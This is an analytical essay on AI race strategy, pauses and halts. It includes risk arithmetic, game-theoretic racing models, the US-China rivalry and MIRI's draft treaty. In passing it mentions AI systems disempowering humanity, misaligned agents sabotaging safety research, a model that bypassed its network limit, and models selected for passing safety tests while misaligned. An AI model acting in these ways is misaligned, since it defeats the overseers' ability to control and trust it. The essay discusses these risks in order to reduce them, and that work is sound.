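If the laboratory stops building more capable models, the model it already has remains dangerous, and thieves may want it more than ever. The AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign state. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof warns that spending longer at a critical stage gives capabilities more time to spread. If developers do no useful work in that time, the delay could do more harm than good.

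The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also considers this stage much more frightening than earlier ones. He points out in *AI for AI safety* that precautions may be the only thing preventing the systems from disempowering humanity. The systems could also drive rapid progress if someone put them to work on it. A trustworthy system of similar ability could help people secure computers against attack, watch for rogue agents or detect new diseases early. A laboratory that stops before it can trust its model faces the danger without getting this help.

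A dangerous intermediate stage is a good reason to finish the safety work, but not to release the model unfinished. The laboratory can limit who uses a model it keeps in-house, whereas deployment spreads the model's faults to many more places. Stopping earlier, before near-general systems exist, would avoid the problem altogether. But a halt has its own difficulties, including the "overhangs" mentioned in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which progress builds up and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

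### How long is too long?

An example with invented figures shows how the risks of haste and delay combine. Suppose that remaining at the intermediate stage carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and that safety work reduces the launch risk from 30 per cent after one year to 10 per cent after five and 5 per cent after ten. The last column shows the result if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent instead.

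| Years before launch | Launch risk | Total risk at 5% a year | Total risk at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 43% | 10% |

If the risk of catastrophe before launch is 5 per cent a year, the laboratory does better to wait five years than one or ten. If it launches after one year, most of the risk comes from the launch. If it waits ten years, the launch is safer, but the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe during the wait outweighs that benefit. If the risk is 0.5 per cent a year, waiting adds little risk, and ten years is the best of the three choices.

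Waiting ten years before launch is better than waiting five if the yearly risk is below about 1.1 per cent, and waiting one year is better than waiting five if it is above about 6.1 per cent. Both comparisons assume that the launch risk falls over time. If the launch risk were still 30 per cent after five years of work, the total risk at the higher yearly risk would be about 46 per cent, which is worse than launching after one year.

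A long delay therefore requires measures that make the wait itself safer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would mean a long intermediate stage. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, that decade would be very dangerous. Better security and closer monitoring could reduce the yearly risk, and a plan that includes them may support a much longer wait than one that only stops developers from training new models.

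### What the time can buy

There is also a case for staying at this stage on purpose. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" within it, where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work enormously but cannot yet disempower humanity. He suggests reaching it, staying there as long as possible and using the systems heavily for safety. The systems could do alignment research, help assess the danger of the next model, and help rivals agree on limits that the rivals can verify.

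Failures at this stage are also more likely to be survivable, so people can learn from them, as they did after the July attack on Hugging Face. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog accepts that developers may not be able to make highly confident arguments for safety while progress is this fast. It proposes trial and error with about half a dozen safeguards, called "bumpers", and expects that no model at the relevant level of capability could defeat them all at once, though it says this is not guaranteed. A developer that keeps correcting its models until they pass the same tests may eventually select misaligned models that are good at passing them.

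Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons would carry over to an AI powerful enough to prevent people from recovering. In their online supplement, they call it wildly unrealistic to expect researchers to deal with all the differences in advance. Near-general AI may also be harder to survive than the optimists expect. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, AI systems not far beyond human level cause the catastrophe.

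The main disagreement is over how much of what people learn from one generation of AI applies to the next. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose the company pauses for a year at the start of the 18 months and moves the computing power it used for building better models into safety research. If everything it learns stays useful, the chance of catastrophe falls by 60 percentage points, from 75 per cent to 15. If half the knowledge is no longer useful by the end, the chance falls by 44 points. The pause would still be worthwhile in that case, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more of the knowledge to become useless.

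Carlsmith is unsure whether the sweet spot will exist, or last long enough to use. Sabotage by misaligned agents would also be a problem for any plan that relies on automated safety research.

### Is it better to slow down early or late?

A country that can delay for only a limited time before a rival catches up must choose when to delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. The project would rather use most of that year late in the transition to superintelligence. Going too fast is more dangerous at that stage, and each month of delay is more useful because the AI systems are better at alignment and governance work.

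This is a reason to avoid some simple rules. Suppose the government makes each company use 70 per cent of its computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for building better models. Most of the delay would come while AI was still relatively weak, which the group calls the opposite of what it wants. It would prefer to limit the danger itself, for instance to an average of about 1 per cent a month for each company. Companies would then slow down when the danger was high and could go faster when they had a strong safety case. The group accepts that such a rule would depend on subjective estimates, and that companies would press the assessors to lower them.

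Gan tested early and late pauses using the group's figures, and an early pause was usually better. Knowledge gained at the start protects everything that comes after it, and the first model is the least dangerous one to wait with. Even if safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause was still the beginning. If half of early knowledge lost its value, the best time was about two months later, but the delay made almost no difference. Delaying the pause helped noticeably only when both were true. The best pause then began after about nine months and left the risk at 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

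A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), reaches a similar result for companies that do not slow down. If they move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as early. Gan's period begins with the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project is confident that developers should be slowing down aggressively by about then. Its members' median estimates for the Automated Coder's arrival range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before it arrives. Gan's result is a reason not to wait until much later in the period, but it doesn't apply to a pause that begins before it.

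Slowing down sooner also has practical advantages. The AI Futures Project notes that governments would gain experience and set a precedent. If they wait, they may change their minds, or may not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Slowing down early may also give companies time to improve their security before they have anything more valuable to steal. Carlsmith adds that using restraint early may not leave less of it for later, because people who have practised it may find it easier the next time. A near-general system would also be worth a great deal of money, so its owner would find it harder to stop after building it than before.

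A developer that waits until near the end to pause could easily wait too long. In Gan's model, a short pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the total risk if it starts after about month 16 of the 18, because the current AI is by then very dangerous to keep running and little of the danger counted in the total is still to come. This result assumes that the danger ends when the final AI is complete. If the danger continued, a late pause would be more useful because the knowledge gained could also reduce the later risk.

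## Does racing a less careful rival reduce the total risk?

The argument for racing is that someone will soon launch a dangerous system whatever the laboratory does, so people are safer if the most careful developer launches first. The laboratory's leaders might use this argument to justify releasing a model they know to be dangerous.

The argument for racing has four premises. The rival must be close enough to launch before the laboratory can finish its safety work. The rival's launch must be more dangerous than the laboratory's. Being first must end the race, or at least let the winner shape what comes after. The laboratory's speed must not make the rival go faster. If any of these premises is false, racing may raise the total risk.

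### When is it safer to launch first?

Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if the laboratory launches now, p1 the chance if it launches after waiting, and r the chance if the rival launches. Let q be the chance that the rival launches during the wait. Assume for the moment that the first launch ends the race, so that only one system is ever launched. Launching now then carries a risk of p0, and waiting carries a risk of

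q × r + (1 − q) × p1.

Launching now is safer only if p0 is the smaller of the two, which means that

q > (p0 − p1) / (r − p1).

The top of the fraction is the risk the laboratory removes by waiting. The bottom is the extra risk if the rival overtakes it. Suppose the laboratory's risk is 40 per cent now and 10 per cent after waiting, and the rival's is 60 per cent. The threshold is 30 divided by 50, or 60 per cent. If the leaders think the rival has an even chance of launching first, the total risk from waiting is 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from launching now, so waiting is safer even though the rival is more dangerous.

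| Own risk now | Own risk after waiting | Rival's risk | Launching now is safer if the chance of being overtaken exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 10% | 90% | 38% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 15% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

A laboratory has no reason to hurry if its rival is no riskier than it is today. Even if the rival is certain to launch first, people face the same 40 per cent risk as if the laboratory had launched immediately. The case for racing is strongest when waiting would achieve little, either because the model is already fairly safe or because the safety work is making no progress. The case is weak when the laboratory has found a serious fault and has a good chance of repairing it.

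The leaders may also misjudge their rival. Suppose two equally careful laboratories each put their own risk at 40 per cent if they launch now and 10 per cent if they wait, and each believes the other's risk is 60 per cent. If each thinks the other has a 70 per cent chance of launching first, both will hurry to launch. People then face a 40 per cent risk when they could have faced 10 per cent. A rival can also be further from launching than it seems. Allied scientists who feared a German atomic bomb eventually learned that Germany was not close to building one.

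The value of q can also change with the laboratory's own behaviour. The leaders may have based their estimate of 70 per cent on how the rival behaves while everyone is hurrying. If the rival slowed down on seeing the laboratory hold back, and q fell to 50 per cent, waiting would be safer after all.

### What if the first launch does not end the race?

A successful launch may not stop the rival. Suppose both companies launch sooner or later. People then avoid a catastrophe only if both launches go well. If the laboratory launches now, the total risk is

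1 − (1 − p0) × (1 − r),

or 76 per cent with the figures above. If it waits, p1 replaces p0 and the total is 64 per cent, whichever company goes first. Waiting is therefore always safer in this case, however reckless the rival. The laboratory cannot change the rival's risk, so it can only reduce its own.

Racing can reduce the total risk only if the winner can stop its rivals. Suppose a successful launch gives the laboratory a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival, while a successful launch by the rival would not stop the laboratory. Launching now is then safer only if the chance of being overtaken is above about 78 per cent. If the chance of stopping the rival is less than one in three, launching now is never safer with these figures.

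Stopping a foreign rival that refuses to cooperate might take sabotage or force. The laboratory could also use its system for defence, or to help the rival repair its model. If that halved the risk from the rival's later launch, it would count as much in this calculation as a 50 per cent chance of preventing the launch. But the laboratory could do some of this without launching. It is also more likely to finish a safety method if it waits, and the rival could lower its own risk by adopting that method.

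### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might create these risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

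A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it wins half the time, and each win is now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

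s = μ / (2e),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other's, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so the weaker team takes fewer precautions. The stronger team wins, but it has also cut its safety, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If both capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, so its launch is dangerous when the lead is narrow. The average chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

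The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster in four cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a higher μ, meaning that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. More teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

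Information increases the risk in this model because a team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. The teams cannot respond to what they learn by agreeing to slow down. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the first AI ends the race.

In the model, all the teams have the same values and take different precautions only because their capabilities differ. That weakens the case for a careful developer racing to be first. If it wins narrowly, it may have given up most of the caution that made it the better winner. A large lead is more useful, but only if the developer uses it to improve safety.

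### Can rivals slow down together?

Economists have since modelled races in which firms can change speed and a launch does not end the contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing removes this risk only once safety has caught up.

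A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on how large the danger of racing is compared with two limits:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), they cannot sustain pacing, because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, they may settle into racing or into pacing.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot. The leader would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

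In one of the paper's illustrations, g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If the unit were a year and the danger constant, the chance of disaster in each year of racing would be about 39 per cent at the first limit and 63 per cent at the second. The values are arbitrary, and smaller profits from speed would lower both limits. Still, firms that care only about profit may accept a very high risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as a cost of disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

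In the middle range, both firms would usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This reduces its earnings by only about 1.5 per cent, but a company that expects its rival to keep racing still has no reason to slow down. A firm that is already far ahead of safety may keep racing anyway, because safety would take too long to catch up.

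Knowing that a rival is close encourages risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses only once. Here, companies can watch each other and react, so the same knowledge helps to sustain pacing. If firms can hide their internal models for a time before deploying them, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes it more tempting to abandon pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time before rivals find out.

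In this newer model, the danger depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety, not on which firm leads. Racing by the leader can therefore never reduce the total risk. The model helps explain when companies will race, but anyone who wants to justify racing still has to show that the rival is less careful.

A rival may also become less careful because it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, gives the payoffs. An unsafe choice earns 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. The player who has made more progress at the end wins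 a prize of 100, but each unsafe choice adds to a risk borne only by the player who made it.

In the experiment, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. The researchers had also planned to compare different levels of risk, but the data did not support the difference they expected. People's general attitude to risk did not explain their choices either. The game had small stakes and no shared catastrophe, so it is weak evidence of how often a company would gamble. But the result does suggest that r, the rival's risk, could rise as the laboratory pulls ahead.

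### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known argument for racing is about rivalry between countries. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to build it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Amodei wrote the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the West would keep the position it held at the end of the Cold War. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

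*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other country is racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing add three arguments. Aligned AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it earlier. Alignment research may need more capable models, both as subjects of study and to do some of the research. And if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a small lead could become a very large one. The second argument matters most to the break-even condition. If researchers can learn little from the present model, waiting will not bring p1 far below p0, which lowers the threshold for launching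 now.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example of how a government might reason. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop one. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it regards any Chinese success as a catastrophe. A government that reasons this way will go ahead, because it sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as better than a 20 per cent chance.

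The break-even condition gives the same answer. Here p0 is 10 per cent, p1 is zero because the United States never launches, and r is 100 per cent, so the threshold is 10 per cent. The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese launch is above it. But suppose China has the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, and the US government considers Chinese dominance a tenth as bad as human extinction. Then r is 19 per cent and the threshold is about 53 per cent, so the United States should hold back. If dominance is half as bad as extinction, the threshold is about 18 per cent, and racing is narrowly justified.

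People who agree about the technical risk can still disagree about racing because they fear different outcomes. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Others may consider permanent tyranny nearly as bad as extinction and much more likely. Some opponents of racing think nobody will be able to control the system. In that case, everyone loses everything, including the winner of the race, and the developer's nationality doesn't affect the risk.

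The argument about China also does not justify one American company racing another. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which would leave a leading US company several months for safety work. The US government could make that company's domestic rivals wait too.

### What would it take to win safely?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes the race itself extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack data centres and chip factories before its adversary finished building superintelligence. It might use hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

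The United States could avoid an attack in three ways, but none of them justifies racing. Its adversaries might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Its adversaries might believe they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety. The United States may also lose its lead if China can steal the work, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

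*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The break-even condition can include this danger. If racing adds a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic war to the laboratory's 40 per cent launch risk, the total risk of going first is 46 per cent, and the break-even threshold rises from 60 per cent to 72 per cent.

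The argument is weaker if the advantage is large but not decisive. China might then fear losing the race, but not enough to risk a nuclear war. But the reason to race would also be weaker, because the loser could recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead. A country with the thirtieth generation of an AI system might dominate one with the fifteenth, but perhaps not one with the twenty-ninth. Theft and sabotage would make such a lead hard to keep. An AI that rapidly improved itself might provide one, but that is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it.

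Racing also interferes with the work that is supposed to make winning safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the models at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Safety researchers may need stronger models, as some claim, but they also need time to work with them.

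Some dangers of a race would remain even if AI were aligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Alignment directly addresses only the first. The others also require laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which are harder to speed up than research.

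Misuse is a particular problem for the argument that a democracy should race. The few people in charge of a decisive military system would have power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a coup would become far more likely, and that a fast, secret project would leave the public little chance to prevent one. They agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be preferable to one led by China, but doubt that the United States would stay democratic after winning such a race. This risk reduces the difference between the two outcomes, though it does not make them equally bad, and the argument for racing depends on that difference.

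### Would each side rather not race?

Supporters of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a version in which racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. To reflect their arguments, they then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because it is so dangerous, lower racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce several risks at once.

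This makes the contest a trust dilemma, which is also how Katzke and Futerman describe it. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. If c is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 5c and racing is worth 3c + (1 − c), so restraint is better whenever c is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, so the exact threshold means little, but it shows why a country can choose restraint without being certain that its rival will do the same. The worse a mutual race would be, the less confident the country needs to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

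The weak point is the value assigned to racing alone. Someone who expects a lone democratic winner to secure a lasting peace would set that value above 5, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma again. Arguments about verification will not persuade that person, because they would want to race even if they knew China had stopped.

For everyone else, much depends on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to general AI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited a study that found no good evidence in public statements or spending that China was racing. These observations are more than a year old and would need checking before anyone relied on them. They also warned that a country that races because it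 expects its rival to race may persuade the rival that it has no choice, a concern that depends less on when they were writing.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. They do discuss another response to a racing rival, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, countries would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly or by cyberattack, and with missiles as a last resort. A country could slow a rival this way without having to outrun it. The approach would probably not work for long, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres that others can find and attack. A country that misjudged what was happening inside one of those data centres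 could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

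## What does stopping prevent, and what does it leave in place?

The laboratory could stop building stronger models and press others to stop too, rather than race or sabotage its rival. The effect would depend on who stops, which activities they give up and what would let them start again.

### Kinds of halt

A laboratory that stops alone will not cause a catastrophe with a stronger model, but a rival still may. The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

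The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, and copying may explain why a six-month lead could take that long to close. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress when it is six months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the rate of copying to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the model shows how closing a six-month gap could take a year but is not evidence that it would.

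A developer can also stop some activities and continue others:

| Activity that stops | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Misuse and accidents in places the developer does not control | Use inside the company, theft, work on stronger models |
| Use inside the company | Sabotage of research and of the next model's training | Theft, and harm from copies that customers already use |
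| Training stronger models | The transition risk of each new model | The state risk of existing models, and progress in methods |
| Research into better methods | A steady fall in the computing power needed to build a dangerous model | Everything existing models can already do |

If the laboratory stopped only its training runs, the model that got round its network limit could still be at work inside the company.

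A halt can end on a fixed date, when a condition is met, or never. A date is easy to agree on, but it may arrive before the engineers have found the fault. A condition ties the restart to safety, but people may disagree about whether it has been met.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop large-scale training and much AI research worldwide, but people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

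The main limits apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, that developers use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may do it without asking |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers must report it first, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may do it |
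| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may do it |

The upper limit on training is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount.

For that reason, the treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars.

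To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

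Inspectors would be helped by how few companies make advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used to make them. Research is harder to monitor because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of many of them.

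The draft has some weak points. It gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared site, but the paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. Inspections of suspected secret sites would need the Executive Council's consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence agencies to check on the other.

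If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, then sabotage its AI projects and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A nuclear power that had never signed the agreement would have made no such promise, so enforcing the rules against it could start a war.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development would then continue in a cautious project under global monitoring. They think this could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

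### What the agreement needs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence carries even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. They also assume that building stronger AI will still require thousands of specialised chips. If someone found a method that needed only a few, inspectors could no longer find the projects they were supposed to stop.

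Another assumption is that existing models are safe enough to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. After that, inspectors would have to check how people were using models, which would be much harder and more intrusive than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

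That assumption looked weaker by November 2026, when METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. If governments signed the treaty now, companies would still have the models that provided this help. The research restrictions would also apply to work done by AI, but an inspector might struggle to tell a data centre used to improve training methods from one used to write software for customers. Scher and colleagues described their proposal as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress could undermine it.

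### What if rivals continue?

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a halt by one company or country would not be credible without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by cautious developers alone would fail, so the halt they propose covers every country.

A developer that stops alone can raise or lower the total risk, depending on whether the first launch ends the race. In the earlier example, the risk is 40 per cent if the laboratory launches now and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the rival is certain to launch and the first launch ends the race, a permanent halt by the laboratory raises the total risk from 40 per cent to 60. But if neither launch would stop the other, 60 per cent is the lowest total the laboratory can achieve, and launching would add to it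 even after the laboratory had finished its safety work.

### Does progress jump when a halt ends?

Developers may be able to make up for lost time after a halt. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) illustrates this worry with the example of a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

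*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave people less time to examine each system, correct it and intervene. A pause could therefore do more harm than good if it made such jumps more likely.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that the overhang argument needs two claims. One is that researchers make most progress on alignment by studying models close to superhuman ability. The other is that development speeds up so much after a pause that researchers have learned less by the time AI reaches a given level than they would have without the pause. The post disputes the second claim because a pause directly gives researchers more time, and it would be surprising if faster development afterwards took away more time than the pause had added.

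Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the speed of progress. These assumptions allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a company stops building stronger models for a year at the start of the 18-month period described earlier, then resumes with the usual half of its computing power. It now progresses twice as fast as it would have at the start. Development takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's halt delays the final model by only about five months. The second half of the gain in capability, where most of the danger lies, takes about 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

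On these figures, the overhang cancels more than half of the delay and leaves researchers less time with the most dangerous models. But AI still reaches every level of capability later than it would have without the halt, so if safety knowledge grows steadily with time, researchers know more at each level. The halt leaves them worse off only if they must learn much of what they need from the strongest models, which is the first claim in the overhang argument.

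Governments could also prevent the jump by limiting how fast companies develop AI after the halt. Gan calculates that a company restarting after a year could follow its original schedule by using one eighth of its computing power, instead of one half, to build stronger models.

Heninger found little evidence of overhangs in the history of other technologies. Heninger counts land speed records as a partial case, but their rapid progress did not last. The US Navy between the world wars may be a similar case, though the navies of the other great powers are not. This history is weak evidence about AI, because during a halt companies would still have reason to buy chips to run existing models for customers.

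MIRI's draft would limit an overhang by stopping research into better chips and allowing the Executive Council to cap yearly chip production. It would also restrict research into algorithms, because limits on computing power may do little to slow that research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined a catalogue of past innovations and calculated how many of them could have been developed under various limits on computing power. It concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Limits 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025 might slow it somewhat.

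### What happens to the models that already exist?

Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's upper limit. Developers had published the weights of many, and nobody can recall those copies. The treaty would let people keep using these models but forbid large amounts of further training.

A halt would not stop someone from stealing the laboratory's model. Chip controls would make the theft less useful, because a thief with a small cluster could run only a limited number of copies. But a state might have a large hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and inspectors would have to find these too.

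### Would safety research suffer?

During a halt, the laboratory's engineers could spend as long as they needed studying the model that bypassed its network limit. MIRI's draft also lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. But researchers could not study stronger models, which may fail in different ways. Their work might also violate the research restrictions, since a training method that makes models more reliable may make them more capable.

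The halt would also rule out building more capable AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues consider that plan an irresponsible gamble. For it to work, early general AI would have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work from it while it was misaligned, and they think neither is likely. A more capable system might do the research better, but building it would add to the danger. People who expect near-general AI to be controllable for a time, as Carlsmith hopes, have more reason to worry about halting too soon.

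### Who would hold the power to enforce it?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in monitored sites and tracks researchers. The United States and China would also have a lasting veto over what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research.

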